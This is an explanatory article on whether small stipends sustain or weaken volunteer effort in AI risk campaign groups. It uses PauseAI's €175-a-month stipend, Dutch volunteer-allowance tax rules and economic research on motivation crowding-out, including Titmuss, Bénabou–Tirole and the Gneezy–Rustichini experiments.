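# Do small stipends sustain or erode volunteer effort in AI risk movements?

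## What a volunteer stipend is and what AI risk groups pay

A volunteer stipend is a small, regular payment to someone who works for a cause without a wage. It is a fixed monthly amount, well below what the work would earn on the market, and covers both the volunteer's time and costs. Some groups that campaign on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to offer stipends, hoping that a little money will let committed people do more. An old worry is that people who help because they believe in a cause may feel differently about helping once they are paid, and a group could then spend money and get less work than before.

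AI risk groups press governments to slow or stop the development of AI systems that, in their members' view, could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma in May 2023 and legally based in the Netherlands, has published a good deal about its stipends. In 2025 it called for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The protesters in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) wanted something similar, a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

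The work is ordinary campaigning. Laiba Rehman, a student in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, has put her astrophysics degree on hold. As a PauseAI volunteer, she has handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns, given public talks and helped to set up an emergency protest. Volunteers also run most of the national branches, according to PauseAI's *National groups*. In Australia, seven regulars put in about 40 hours a week between them, a little under six hours each, and PauseAI Australia had received no grants when it asked for money to travel to a training conference. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch has both paid staff and volunteers and costs about £100,000 a year in total. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls such groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates used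 to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and is not a neutral judge, but groups with budgets of this size do have to think carefully about spending a few thousand euros.

### Stipends, reimbursements, microgrants and salaries

Volunteers can receive money in several forms, and people who disagree about "paying volunteers" often have different forms in mind. Expense reimbursement covers what a volunteer has spent, on a train ticket or a box of flyers for example, but not their time. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the board members of its Dutch foundation are unpaid but may claim their costs.

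A microgrant is a one-off payment for a specific project or event. PauseAI first offered less than €1,000 per project and normally paid when the work was finished. The usual limit is now €2,000, and PauseAI typically pays in advance, once the volunteer has signed a letter setting out the deliverables and timeline. The volunteer must report within a month of finishing, and anyone who leaves a project unfinished or unreported cannot get a second grant. PauseAI explicitly excludes ongoing work from these grants.

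A salary pays for time worked under an employment contract and must meet the legal minimum wage. PauseAI also has salaried staff. In 2025 it advertised four paid posts, including the leadership of its British and French branches, after a gift from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk.

A stipend comes regularly, like a salary, but it is too small to live on, and part of it covers the volunteer's costs. A microgrant pays for something the group can look at afterwards, such as a video or a survey, whereas a stipend supports a person for a period, so the group needs another way to find out what that person did.

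### What PauseAI offers

PauseAI offers €2,100 a year, or €175 a month, to volunteers who give an average of eight hours a week. The money has to cover their time, travel, flyers and events, and they cannot claim further expenses. US citizens and residents cannot apply because a separate organisation, PauseAI US, manages volunteers in the US.

At eight hours a week, or 416 hours a year, the stipend works out at about €5.05 an hour. That is roughly a third of the Dutch minimum wage, which rose to €14.71 an hour in January 2026, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax reforms mean incomes will go up across the board in 2026* (2025). Volunteers also cover their own costs from the stipend, so an organiser who spends €25 a month on printing and trains keeps €150, or about €4.33 an hour.

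In December 2025 PauseAI told donors that €175 a month turns someone who can squeeze in a few hours at weekends into someone who can give the work real time. A person on the Dutch minimum wage earns €175, before tax, in about twelve hours, so the stipend could replace about twelve hours of paid work a month. PauseAI asks for nearly 35. The other 23 hours have to come out of free time, and for someone on a higher wage that share is larger. Any effect the stipend has on such a volunteer can therefore come only partly from freeing up hours.

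### The Dutch allowance behind the figure

The amount comes from tax law. *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, PauseAI's 2024 crowdfunding appeal, explained that €2,100 was the most the group could pay a volunteer tax-free in a year under Dutch rules. The appeal gave no other reason for the figure, so there is little reason to read it as an estimate of what keeps a volunteer going.

In Dutch, the allowance is called a *vrijwilligersvergoeding*, "volunteer allowance". The government sets yearly and monthly limits, and an hourly figure that helps to separate volunteering from ordinary work. PauseAI's *Volunteer stipends*, the programme's launch post, lists the limits at that time. *Vrijwilligers 2025* (2025) lists those for 2025, and the accountancy firm RSM lists those for 2026.

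| | Per year | Per month | Per hour (age 21 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch limit at the launch of the stipend | €2,100 | €210 | €5.50 |
| Dutch limit, 2025 | €2,100 | €210 | €5.60 |
| Dutch limit, 2026 | €2,200 | €220 | €5.75 |
| PauseAI's stipend | €2,100 | €175 | about €5.05 |

PauseAI's stipend stays within the hourly limit only if volunteers work enough hours. At the limit of €5.75 an hour, €2,100 a year corresponds to 365 hours, or about seven a week. A volunteer who drops to five hours a week receives about €8 an hour, which is above the limit. VCA's *Expense reimbursement for volunteers* notes that the 2026 limit is only €3.40 an hour for volunteers aged 20 or younger, and many student campaigners are that young. PauseAI pays a flat monthly sum rather than an hourly rate, so the tax office may not ever do this calculation.

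The Dutch allowance is meant to repay volunteers' costs, but organisations increasingly use the maximum as a reward for effort. Eugène Heijnen, then state secretary for taxation, acknowledged this in October 2025 in a letter answering senators' questions, which appears in *Vragen naar aanleiding van brief vergoeding vrijwilligerswerk* (2025) from the finance ministry's directorate for direct taxes, Directie Directe Belastingen & Toeslagen. He wrote that payment for time or effort falls outside the scheme. The flat rate exists to save volunteers from claiming every small expense, so below the ceiling the tax office presumes that the money repaid costs and asks for no receipts. Heijnen considered abolishing the flat rate but rejected the idea because of the paperwork that would follow.

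PauseAI tells its volunteers that the stipend should cover their time, and at launch it compared the allowance to a very low hourly wage. That does not fit the minister's account, but the government's own guide for organisations, Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Working with volunteers*, also describes a tax-free fee for the tasks that volunteers carry out. The difference may never matter to the tax office as long as the total stays under the ceiling. It could matter to volunteers, who may see money for train fares quite differently from money for their time.

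If a volunteer's stipend and reimbursements together exceed the annual limit, the flat-rate scheme stops applying to the whole amount. Suppose that in 2026 a volunteer receives the €2,100 stipend and the group also reimburses €150 in train fares. The total is €2,250, which is €50 over the limit, so the volunteer has to prove the costs with receipts or owe tax on the full €2,250. PauseAI simplifies the rule for its volunteers, describing it as a legal ban on reimbursing additional costs. The law is slightly looser than that. An organisation may reimburse any amount of real, documented expenses tax-free, as VCA's *Volunteer compensation and expense reimbursement* also states. But if it pays a flat allowance and reimburses a few claims on top, it has to keep the total within the limit, which leaves PauseAI room for €100 per volunteer in 2026.

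Employment law is the more expensive risk. Under the Enterprise Agency's guidance, the tax office may presume an employment contract if no other volunteer could take the person's place, the payment counts as wages, and the group and the volunteer have an employer-employee relationship. The volunteer then has a right to the minimum wage, holidays and sick pay. The minimum wage alone for PauseAI's 416 hours a year would be about €6,119, nearly three times the stipend. This probably limits how closely a group can supervise the people it pays, because fixed duties and regular instructions are a large part of what makes a group look like an employer.

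All of this applies to the Netherlands. PauseAI has had branches in more than a dozen countries, and it leaves recipients elsewhere to work out what they owe where they live.

### What volunteers promise in return

In its 2024 appeal, PauseAI asked for €42,000, enough for 20 local organisers for a year. Each would host at least six events a year, and at least three of those had to be "impact-focused", such as a protest, a letter-writing session or an afternoon of flyering. Six events is a modest minimum for 416 hours of work, about one every 70 hours, but events are easier to verify than hours worked at home.

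PauseAI argued in its launch post that stipends would remove some financial barriers and spare everyone the chore of reimbursements. It also expected an "extra psychological incentive", which it said would come from the organiser having an agreement. The agreement would let PauseAI set guidelines and ask for check-ins. If stipends work that way, some of their effect comes from the agreement, and a group could get it by asking unpaid volunteers to sign something similar. PauseAI already has unpaid roles with set expectations, such as places on its onboarding, communications and software teams, which it has advertised at two to five hours a week for three months with no mention of money.

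The group also listed for donors the ways the scheme might fail. If it explained its expectations badly, organisers might work on the wrong things or not work hard enough. If it controlled them too tightly, it might reduce their initiative and motivation. Trying to fix either problem can easily cause the other.

The later terms lean towards control. In a draft on a preview copy of its website, PauseAI sets a term of six months at €175 a month and requires recipients to meet the organising director or the head of their national branch every month to discuss progress and goals. Payment continues only if the volunteer keeps contributing and stays in "alignment" with the group's priorities, and PauseAI may end the stipend if the volunteer does not honour the agreement. It prefers applicants with a record of consistent work. The public page, as of 26 April 2026, still gives the annual sum and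 the eight-hour average and refers applicants to a formal agreement for the full conditions, but it does not mention the monthly meetings or the six-month term. The stricter rules may be in force through the agreement, or they may never have been adopted.

It is also unclear whether PauseAI is still paying stipends at the end of 2026. Its December 2025 appeal sought €21,000 for at least ten stipends through the year, half the number it had hoped for in 2024. At one point its donation page showed €10,607.84 from 46 donations, enough for five. PauseAI's microgrants page still directs people with continuing work to the stipend programme, but its 2026 policy plan lists staff, freelancers and microgrants among the planned spending and does not mention stipends, though they could fall under "other costs". PauseAI once counted more than a hundred volunteers, so even at full size the programme would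 reach only a small minority of them.

### The unpaid counterpart in the United States

PauseAI US, which is independent of the other branches, fills a similar role without a stipend. It has advertised for local group leaders to work five to ten hours a week in a part-time volunteer role. On the effective altruism movement's jobs board, the entry *Local Group Leader* lists five to fifteen hours and is marked "Volunteer". The leaders recruit other volunteers, meet elected officials, gather petition signatures and deal with local media, which is at least as demanding as six events a year. Neither notice offers pay, and there is no public sign that PauseAI US has since begun to pay its local leaders. It does pay staff, and salaries were by far the largest cost in its budget for early 2025.

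Comparing how long local leaders stay at the two organisations would prove very little about stipends. The countries differ, as do the political openings and the support a paid office can give, and any of these differences could have a much larger effect than €175 a month.

### How much, how long and who

Whether a stipend works depends on how it affects the amount people do, how long they stay, and who volunteers in the first place. It can help with one of these and hurt another.

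How much people do depends on why they do it. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do something for its own sake or for its cause, without outside reward. Image motivation is wanting to be seen, by others or by oneself, as someone who helps. Crowding out happens when payment reduces either motivation, and crowding in happens when payment increases either. A stipend can crowd out motivation and still increase the total work done. For example, an organiser might give six hours a week unpaid. A stipend might lead her to add three hours but also make the work feel a little more like a job, which leads her to do one hour less. She would then work eight hours, so the group would gain even though her motivation had fallen. If the change in feeling reduced her work by four hours instead, she would work five, and the group would be paying for less work than it used to get for free.

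Retention is the share of volunteers still active after a stated time. If ten start in January and six remain in July, six-month retention is 60 per cent. Retention does not measure accountability, which is whether volunteers do the work they agreed to do and whether anyone can check and respond if they do not. A stipend might keep a volunteer on the list for a full six-month term even though they start doing less work in the second month.

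A selection effect, meaning a change in who volunteers rather than in how hard the same people work, is the hardest of these to see from inside a group. A stipend may bring in people who could not volunteer without the money, or people who care less about the cause. PauseAI also selects volunteers itself, because it prefers to pay proven contributors. Its paid volunteers would probably work harder and stay longer than its unpaid ones even if the money had no effect, because it chose them for those qualities.

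Researchers have two main ways around this. In a randomised experiment, they decide by chance who gets paid, so the paid and unpaid groups start out alike on average and a later difference can be attributed to the payment. PauseAI could run a small one by drawing ten names from a longer list of suitable applicants. In a natural experiment, researchers instead use an outside event, such as a change in tax law that raises what some volunteers receive for reasons unrelated to their commitment. The €100 increase in the Dutch ceiling in 2026 is such an event, but it is probably too small to show anything.

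## Why a small payment might weaken or strengthen volunteering

The best-known case against paying people who help others comes from Richard Titmuss, a British social policy researcher. His book *The Gift Relationship* (1970) compared countries that relied on unpaid blood donors with countries that bought blood, and concluded that buying blood makes people less willing to give it. Psychologists came to a similar worry through laboratory experiments. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) notes that the two literatures hardly cite each other. Economists have since tried to work out when such an effect would be large enough to matter.

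### Titmuss and the gift of blood

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a market in blood only adds an option, since anyone who wants to give blood for nothing can still do so. Singer (1973), in *Altruism and Commerce*, defended Titmuss by arguing that the market changes what the gift means. In Britain no patient could buy blood, so every patient depended on the goodwill of strangers, and donors knew it. Where blood is for sale, a patient with money can do without that goodwill. A donor who gave because others relied on him then loses part of his reason to give, even if nobody has offered to pay him.

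Titmuss's figures fit this story. In England and Wales, where all donors were unpaid, donations rose by 277 per cent between 1948 and 1968. In New York, which had both paid and unpaid donors, voluntary community donations fell from 20 per cent of the supply in 1956 to 1 per cent in 1966. Japan began paying donors in the early 1950s, came to buy 98 per cent of its blood and still ran short. But these places differed in many other ways, and unpaid donations would also fall if the same donors started taking the money. Singer accepted that the comparison was inconclusive but argued that it shifted the burden of proof to anyone who denied the effect. Frey and Jegen, who share Titmuss's conclusion, thought he had no serious evidence for it.

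Arrow also worried about using up altruism, which he saw as a scarce resource. Singer thought altruism was more like an ability that weakens without use. He cited an experiment in which drivers were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed someone helping another driver.

If Titmuss is right, much of the damage from a stipend occurs among people who never receive it. PauseAI's last appeal was for about ten stipends, so most of its volunteers would get nothing and would learn that the group now pays others for some of the work they do for free. A study that followed only the ten recipients would miss this effect.

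Titmuss also complained about who payment attracts. American blood was much more likely to infect patients with hepatitis, and he thought commercial blood banks attracted less regular donors. A campaign group could have the same problem, since it cannot easily check whether an applicant cares about the cause.

### Rewards that feel like control

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need, among other things, to feel that they choose what they do and that they are good at it. A reward can affect both feelings, so the same €175 payment could weaken or strengthen a volunteer's interest in the work. If she thinks the group is using the money to steer her, she begins to see the money as her reason for working, and her own interest declines. Her interest may grow if she takes the money as a sign that she has done well.

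*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and found that tangible rewards made people less inclined to continue with a task once they were free to stop. A rival review had called the effect "largely a myth". Deci and his colleagues replied that that review had included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose.

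That reply makes the theory harder to apply to campaigning, because a lot of campaigning is dull. Most people who hand out leaflets in the rain do it because they care about the result, not for pleasure, and a payment may not weaken that motive the way it weakens someone's interest in a puzzle.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought the idea into economics as crowding theory. He extended it to commands and fines, and allowed for crowding in as well as crowding out. In Frey and Jegen's version, a person works until the burden of one more hour equals the benefit she gets from it. A payment offsets part of that burden, which is the ordinary price effect. It may also make the hour less satisfying, and effort falls if this loss outweighs the price effect. *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?*, by Frey and Goette, found that Swiss volunteers who received rewards worked less.

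Crowding theory also implies that supervision does the most harm when it is personal. Frey and Jegen cite a study of 116 managers in Dutch firms. Regular, formal evaluation was associated with longer hours when a distant parent company did it, and with shorter hours when the firm's own chief executive did. Chief executives may have most closely watched the managers who were already working the least. Still, the monthly meetings in PauseAI's draft terms are personal supervision.

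### A favour or a badly paid job

A payment may weaken volunteering because it is small. People who help for nothing think of it as a favour, but once they are paid, they may compare the money with a wage. Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011) note in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* that payment can change how people perceive a task in this way. PauseAI's stipend is generous as a thank-you, but it is about a third of the Dutch minimum wage.

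Frey and Jegen retell an old Jewish fable in which bigots send a gang to jeer at a Jewish tailor outside his shop. He gives each of them a dime. The next day he says he can afford only a nickel, and they grumble but accept it. On the third day he offers a penny, and they leave, refusing to jeer for so little. They had originally come for free, but the dime gave them a new reason to come, and a penny was too little to keep them coming for that reason. The fable is not evidence, and volunteers differ from the gang, but a group whose funding runs out halfway through a stipend programme would unintentionally be doing what the tailor did.

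### What the money can add

A stipend may be the only way some people can afford to volunteer. *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers* (Tassi and Voorintholt, 2026) includes their constraint in its model: every hour they volunteer comes out of paid work or free time. This argument is strongest for someone choosing between a café shift and a campaign meeting, and weak for someone whose evenings are already free. PauseAI's stipend replaces the earnings from only about a third of the hours PauseAI asks for, but that could still be enough if losing pay for those hours was what kept someone from volunteering.

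A stipend can also be a form of recognition. An organiser who has run a branch for a year without pay may feel supported when the group finds money for her, which in Frey and Jegen's terms would crowd motivation in. PauseAI's preference for people with a record of consistent work makes it more natural to see the stipend as recognition, but it also gives those who do not get one a reason to feel overlooked. Recognition does not have to cost €2,100 a year, since positive feedback also increased motivation in the studies that Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled.

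The third benefit is an agreement that both sides can invoke. Once they have settled on eight hours a week, the group can ask what the volunteer did with the time, and the volunteer can ask for training, clear priorities or an answer to her emails. Frey and Osterloh, writing about managers, favour fixed pay together with fair procedures and relational contracts, which rest more on a continuing relationship than on enforceable terms. Unpaid volunteers can make such agreements too, so the payment adds only the group's power to withhold it. According to self-determination theory, that power could make a volunteer feel controlled.

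### When more pay produces less effort

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offer a more precise account of how payment might backfire. In their model, payment doesn't change a person's values, but it does change how much her work reveals about them.

Suppose a volunteer does an amount of work *a*. Each unit is worth v_a to her, because she cares about the cause or enjoys the work. The work has a cost C(a), which climbs faster the more she does. The group pays her *y* per unit, and v_y is the value she places on each euro. Her direct benefit is

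(v_a + v_y y) a − C(a)

People differ in both v_a and v_y, and nobody else can observe either. Other people do see *a* and *y*, and they draw conclusions. E(v_a | a, y) is their best guess at how much she cares about the work, given what she does and what she earns from it. E(v_y | a, y) is their best guess at how much she cares about money. She wants the first guess to be high and the second to be low, so the model adds a reputational term:

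μ_a E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y E(v_y | a, y)

Here μ_a is the weight she gives to seeming public-spirited, and μ_y is the weight she gives to not seeming greedy. Both weights grow with *x*, the visibility of what she does. The volunteer can also be her own audience, because she will later remember what she did better than why she did it, so paying her in secret does not remove the problem.

With no payment, extra work is a clear sign of commitment. With a payment, she might be working for the cause or for the money, and observers give her less credit. Bénabou and Tirole get an exact solution by setting the cost at ka²/2, where *k* measures how quickly extra work becomes a burden, and by assuming that v_a and v_y follow bell curves. In the simplest case the two values are unrelated. If θ is the spread of v_y divided by the spread of v_a, the volunteer chooses

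a = (v_a + v_y y)/k + μ_a ρ(y) − μ_y χ(y)

where

ρ(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²) and χ(y) = θ²y/(1 + θ²y²)

The first part is what she would do if nobody's opinion mattered. ρ measures how strongly extra work counts as a sign of commitment. It equals 1 when the work is unpaid and falls towards 0 as pay rises. χ measures how strongly extra work counts as a sign of greed. It is 0 when the work is unpaid and rises with the first payments. Writing v̄_y for the average value people place on money, a small increase in pay reduces average effort whenever

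v̄_y/k < μ_a · 2θ²y/(1 + θ²y²)² + μ_y · θ²(1 − θ²y²)/(1 + θ²y²)²

The left side is the extra work the money buys, and the right side is the work lost because effort has become a weaker sign of commitment and a stronger sign of greed.

Bénabou and Tirole plot a case in which v_a averages 4, v_y averages 1, θ is 0.2 and nobody worries about seeming greedy (μ_y = 0). When μ_a is 12, one of the values they use, and *k* is 1, average effort is as follows.

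| Pay per unit (y) | Effort due to values and money | Effort due to reputation | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.4 | 16.4 |

A payment of 1 slightly increases the work volunteers do, but a payment of 5 reduces it below the unpaid level, and the group would have to pay more than 9 to restore that level. If volunteers do worry about seeming greedy, even the first euro can reduce effort. The condition for this, at y = 0, simplifies to v̄_y/k < μ_y θ², which is easiest to satisfy where people differ far more in how much they want money than in how committed they are. This may be true of AI risk groups, since almost everyone who joins presumably cares about the risk.

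The table leaves out the money volunteers could earn elsewhere. If they could earn money, *y* is the stipend minus the money value of their time, and the dangerous point moves from zero pay to pay that matches what they could earn. An organiser on PauseAI's stipend who could earn the Dutch minimum wage is still giving up nearly €10 an hour, and her friends can see that she is. Well below the dangerous point, the equation gives little reason to expect a rise in pay to reduce effort. So low pay protects a volunteer's reputation in this model, but it is the problem if she thinks of volunteering as a badly paid job. The protection depends on people believing she could earn more elsewhere, so for a student or someone out of work, even the first euro may look like a gain.

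Volunteers who care about the group may also value the money less because they believe it leaves less for other things they want the group to do. Bénabou and Tirole call this an eviction effect. It would be natural for volunteers to think this way in an organisation as short of money as PauseAI.

One possible remedy is to let people give the money away. *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2005) reports an experiment in which payment cut the supply of female donors by almost half, and letting donors give the payment to charity eliminated the drop. Bénabou and Tirole are less sure that this would always work. Someone who turns money down can look as if she is showing off, so people may accept a payment they would rather not have.

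### Two invented volunteers

An example with invented figures shows how a small payment can lose a volunteer whom a larger one would keep. Anna gets €10 worth of satisfaction and standing from an hour of volunteering. Her next best use of the hour is worth €9, so she volunteers. The group then offers her €5 for the hour, and being paid removes €7 worth of the satisfaction. The hour is now worth 10 − 7 + 5 = €8 to her, so she quits. With the same loss of satisfaction, any payment below €6 would make her quit, while a payment of €8 would make the hour worth €11 and she would stay.

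Ben also values an hour of volunteering at €10, but he could spend that hour on something worth €13 to him, so he does not volunteer. Being paid reduces his satisfaction by only €1. With the €5 stipend, the hour of volunteering is worth 10 − 1 + 5 = €14 to him, so he joins.

The €5 stipend has replaced Anna with Ben. A head count would show no change, but the group is now paying for an hour it used to get free. This could help the group if Ben can reach people it has never reached, but could do serious damage if Anna was the person who kept the branch running. The €8 stipend gets both of them, at a total of €16 for two hours.

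If the payment later stops, Ben leaves, because the hour is worth at most €10 to him and he has something better to do. Anna is harder to predict. She returns if her full €10 of satisfaction comes back, but if the €7 is gone for good, an unpaid hour is worth €3 to her and she stays away.

### Paying for a role or for results

A group can pay someone for holding a role or for what she produces. Much of the criticism from economists concerns payment for output. Frey's *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out* criticises pay that depends on performance measures fixed in advance, the equivalent of giving an organiser €50 for each protest. Frey and Osterloh also prefer fixed pay. On this view, a stipend is safer than a bounty.

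The psychological evidence is less favorable to stipends. In the studies that Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled, rewards for simply doing a task reduced people's later willingness to continue by 0.40 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.36 when the reward depended on finishing the task and 0.28 when it depended on doing the task well. A payment for eight hours a week is closest to the first kind. People can take a reward for good work as praise, which may explain the smaller reduction, but the differences are small and laboratory tasks differ greatly from running a local branch.

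A fixed stipend for eight hours' work also gives a volunteer no financial reason to work a ninth hour, or even the eighth if nobody counts the hours. It can persuade her to take the role and keep it, but her effort then depends on the time the money has freed and on her other motives. A group that wants more certainty about her effort has to add conditions, such as PauseAI's six events a year, and each condition makes the stipend more like payment by results.

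Conditions on a payment can also misdirect effort. Frey and Jegen describe a perfectionist girl whose violin teacher began awarding gold stars for time spent practising. She stopped attempting difficult pieces and played easy ones she already knew. An organiser who must hold six events to receive a stipend could likewise choose easy ones.

### What each account predicts

Some of the entries below extend the reasoning of Titmuss, Deci and Ryan to monthly stipends, which they did not discuss.

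| Account | Amount | Conditions | Publicity | End of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titmuss | Any payment does harm | Make little difference | Spreads the harm to unpaid volunteers | Goodwill returns slowly, if it returns |
| Self-determination theory | Matters less than how the payment feels | Tighter control does more harm | Praise helps, pressure harms | Interest stays below its old level |
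| Crowding theory | Small sums may reduce work, large ones increase it | Personal monitoring harms, support helps | No clear prediction | Work may fall below its old level |
| Badly paid job | Small sums are the worst | Counting hours does harm | Quoting an hourly rate does harm | People stop |
| Freed time | More is better, above all for poorer people | Harm only if they take up time | Makes no difference | People go back to paid work |
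| Recognition | A token is enough | Payment should follow good work | Helps | Can feel like a snub |
| Agreement | A modest sum is enough | Clear duties on both sides help | Helps if others know of the commitment | The obligation lapses |
| Bénabou and Tirole's model | A middling sum may be worse than none | Matter if they change what others can infer | Visible work helps, visible pay may harm | Effort returns to its old level |

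Bénabou and Tirole argue that publicity has a limited effect when people differ in how much they want approval, because praising volunteers more publicly makes others suspect that they volunteer for the praise. In one version of their model, the effect grows only with the cube root of visibility, so a group has to make good work eight times as visible to double the effect.

The predictions differ most about what happens after payment stops. If payment changes what people value, the damage may outlast it. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys, 2001) cites growing evidence that financial incentives can permanently reduce other motives. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people's values stay the same, so once payment stops, unpaid work is again a clear sign of commitment and effort recovers. A study that ends while volunteers are still being paid cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.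 Gneezy and colleagues warn that an incentive can have the desired effect in the short term and still weaken intrinsic motivation, so a six-month stipend might appear to work until it ends.

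## Short experiments on paying people a little to help

Economists have tested these predictions by offering people small sums to help and measuring how much they did. Most of the experiments end within a day, so they measure people's first reaction to an offer. The two best-known experiments were done in Israel.

### Test questions for a tenth of a shekel

In *Pay Enough – Or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test like those used for university admission. They chose questions that depended more on effort than on general knowledge. Every student got 60 shekels for coming. Forty got nothing more, and the other three groups of forty got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

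| Bonus per correct answer | Students | Average correct answers | Students with none correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 28.4 | 4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 40 | 23.1 | 8 |
| 1 shekel | 40 | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 40 | 34.1 | 0 |

People offered the smallest bonus scored worst. Those offered 1 shekel scored much better, and tripling the bonus made no further difference.

The gap between no bonus and the smallest one is less certain than its fame suggests. If the bonus had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, and researchers usually want one in twenty or lower. Much of the gap also comes from students who barely tried. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the averages were 33.1 without a bonus and 30.7 with the smallest one, a difference chance could easily explain. The smallest bonus seems to have lowered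 scores more by leading a few students to give up than by leading everyone to try a little less.

The "unpaid" students in this experiment received a fixed 60 shekels. Students on the smallest bonus earned an average of only 2.3 shekels on top of that. The experiment therefore compares a fixed payment with a fixed payment plus a trivial reward for each piece of work, and a monthly stipend looks more like the fixed payment alone. If the result applies to campaign groups, it is a reason not to top up a stipend with a euro or two per leaflet round.

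### A day of collecting for charity

The other experiment is closer to volunteering. On several days a year, Israeli high-school students go door to door in pairs to collect for a charity. Gneezy and Rustichini studied 90 of these pairs, with students aged about 16. An experimenter told them all that the cause was important and that everyone would learn how much each pair had collected. A third of the pairs were offered no payment. The others were offered a commission of 1% or 10% of what they collected, to split between them.

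| Commission | Pairs | Average collected per pair | Pairs that collected nothing | Average commission per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 238.67 shekels | 3 | – |
| 1% | 30 | 153.67 shekels | 9 | about 1.5 shekels |
| 10% | 30 | 219.33 shekels | 2 | about 22 shekels |

Pairs paid 1% of what they collected raised 36% less than unpaid pairs. Pairs paid 10% raised nearly as much as unpaid pairs, and the small remaining gap could well be due to chance. A charity that paid the 10% out of the donations would have kept about 197 shekels per pair, compared with 239 from unpaid pairs.

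As in Haifa, some people dropped out. Nine of the pairs paid 1% collected nothing, and some of them may never have set off. Among the pairs that collected something, the unpaid pairs averaged 265 shekels and those paid 1% averaged 220, so the pairs that collected nothing account for roughly half of the gap between the two groups' overall averages. An overall gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

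Even that figure may be too generous. Gneezy and Rustichini ran each offer in two groups of 15 pairs but treated all 30 pairs as separate cases. Students normally go out with their school class, and if one class was keener or had richer streets, its whole group would seem to have responded to the offer. On the other hand, each pair carried receipts for only 500 shekels. Five unpaid pairs used all of theirs, compared with only one pair offered 1%, so the limit may have hidden some of what the unpaid pairs could have raised.

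Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of money made people see a favour as a job. Once people see it that way, more money brings more effort, but a small payment brings less effort than no payment at all.

Whether a payment seems small depends on what it is offered for. Gneezy and Rustichini imagine a professor who has to move to a smaller office and gets an extra $200 a month in compensation. She might have minded less if nobody had offered her anything. By that reasoning, PauseAI's €175 a month could still discourage volunteers, even though it is much more than a shekel or two. Someone who gives up her evenings because she fears a catastrophe could find €175 a strange price for them.

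The experimenters also asked other students to play the employer. In the test experiment, 53 students would each earn a shekel for every correct answer by a test-taker and could offer the test-taker a tenth of it as a bonus, which 46 did. At the average scores, an employer would earn 20.8 shekels after paying the bonus and 28.4 without offering it. In the charity experiment, 19 out of 25 chose to be matched with a pair on commission, although the commission came out of their earnings. Most people apparently expect a small payment to help, so an organiser's hunch that it will is weak evidence that it does.

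### Repeating the experiments

Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, repeated the charity collection experiment with 245 pairs of high-school students. Pairs paid a 1% commission again collected less than pairs with no incentive. The original finding was barely distinguishable from chance, so this replication makes it much more believable.

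The new version also addressed two weaknesses in the original. In the original, every pair heard that the cause was important and that its result would be public, so even the unpaid pairs had some encouragement. Asulin and colleagues made this encouragement a separate condition, with a stronger message about the cause and public recognition for the collectors. Those pairs raised more than any others, including the pairs offered 10%. The researchers also told the students clearly that the commission came from research funds, not the charity. The 1% offer still lowered collections, even though the students had no reason to think they were taking money from the cause.

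Knowing that recognition worked is at least as useful to a campaign group as knowing that the 1% commission failed. But the collecting lasted only a day, so the experiment can't show whether public praise would still work in the fifth month.

Other replications have had mixed results. A related study by James Heyman and Dan Ariely (2004) drew the same line between favours and paid work. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, a page in an online record of replications, lists a replication by Imada and colleagues (2022) with 3,302 participants. It supported the claim that the size of a reward matters more when the reward is cash than when it is goods, but the overall result counts as mixed. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated a 2017 study by Matthew Chao on incentives that put people off giving to charity, according to FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding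 out in charitable giving*.

A field test found no evidence for the older psychological claim that pay spoils enjoyable work. In The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, one of the researchers explains that they closely copied the classic design. She adds that earlier support for the claim depended on which outcome researchers had measured and often came from small samples. However, her experiment involved eating cookies, which is usually more pleasant than phoning a politician's office. The result counts against the idea that pay ruins enjoyment, but it is weaker evidence about whether pay ruins a sense of duty.

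### Conference helpers at €1, €5 and €10 an hour

In *How to hire helpers?*, Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2015) tested hourly pay, which is closer to a stipend than commissions or bonuses because it doesn't depend on output. They emailed 2,859 students to ask for help at ESA Europe 2012, an academic conference. Some emails offered nothing in return, while others offered a certificate, free entry to the conference, or a wage of €1, €5 or €10 an hour. Interested students applied and said how much time they would give.

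Among the students who were offered a wage, higher pay brought more applications and more hours. But the emails that offered pay attracted no more applicants than the emails that didn't, and may have attracted fewer. The middle wage is almost exactly what PauseAI's stipend works out to. If its volunteers reacted like these students, advertising the stipend would not attract more applicants.

A group with ten stipends, though, needs only ten people who will turn up, so the hours each person offers may matter more than the number of applications. Stated hours are only a rough guide to who will turn up, because it is easier to offer ten hours in an email than to be at the registration desk at eight in the morning.

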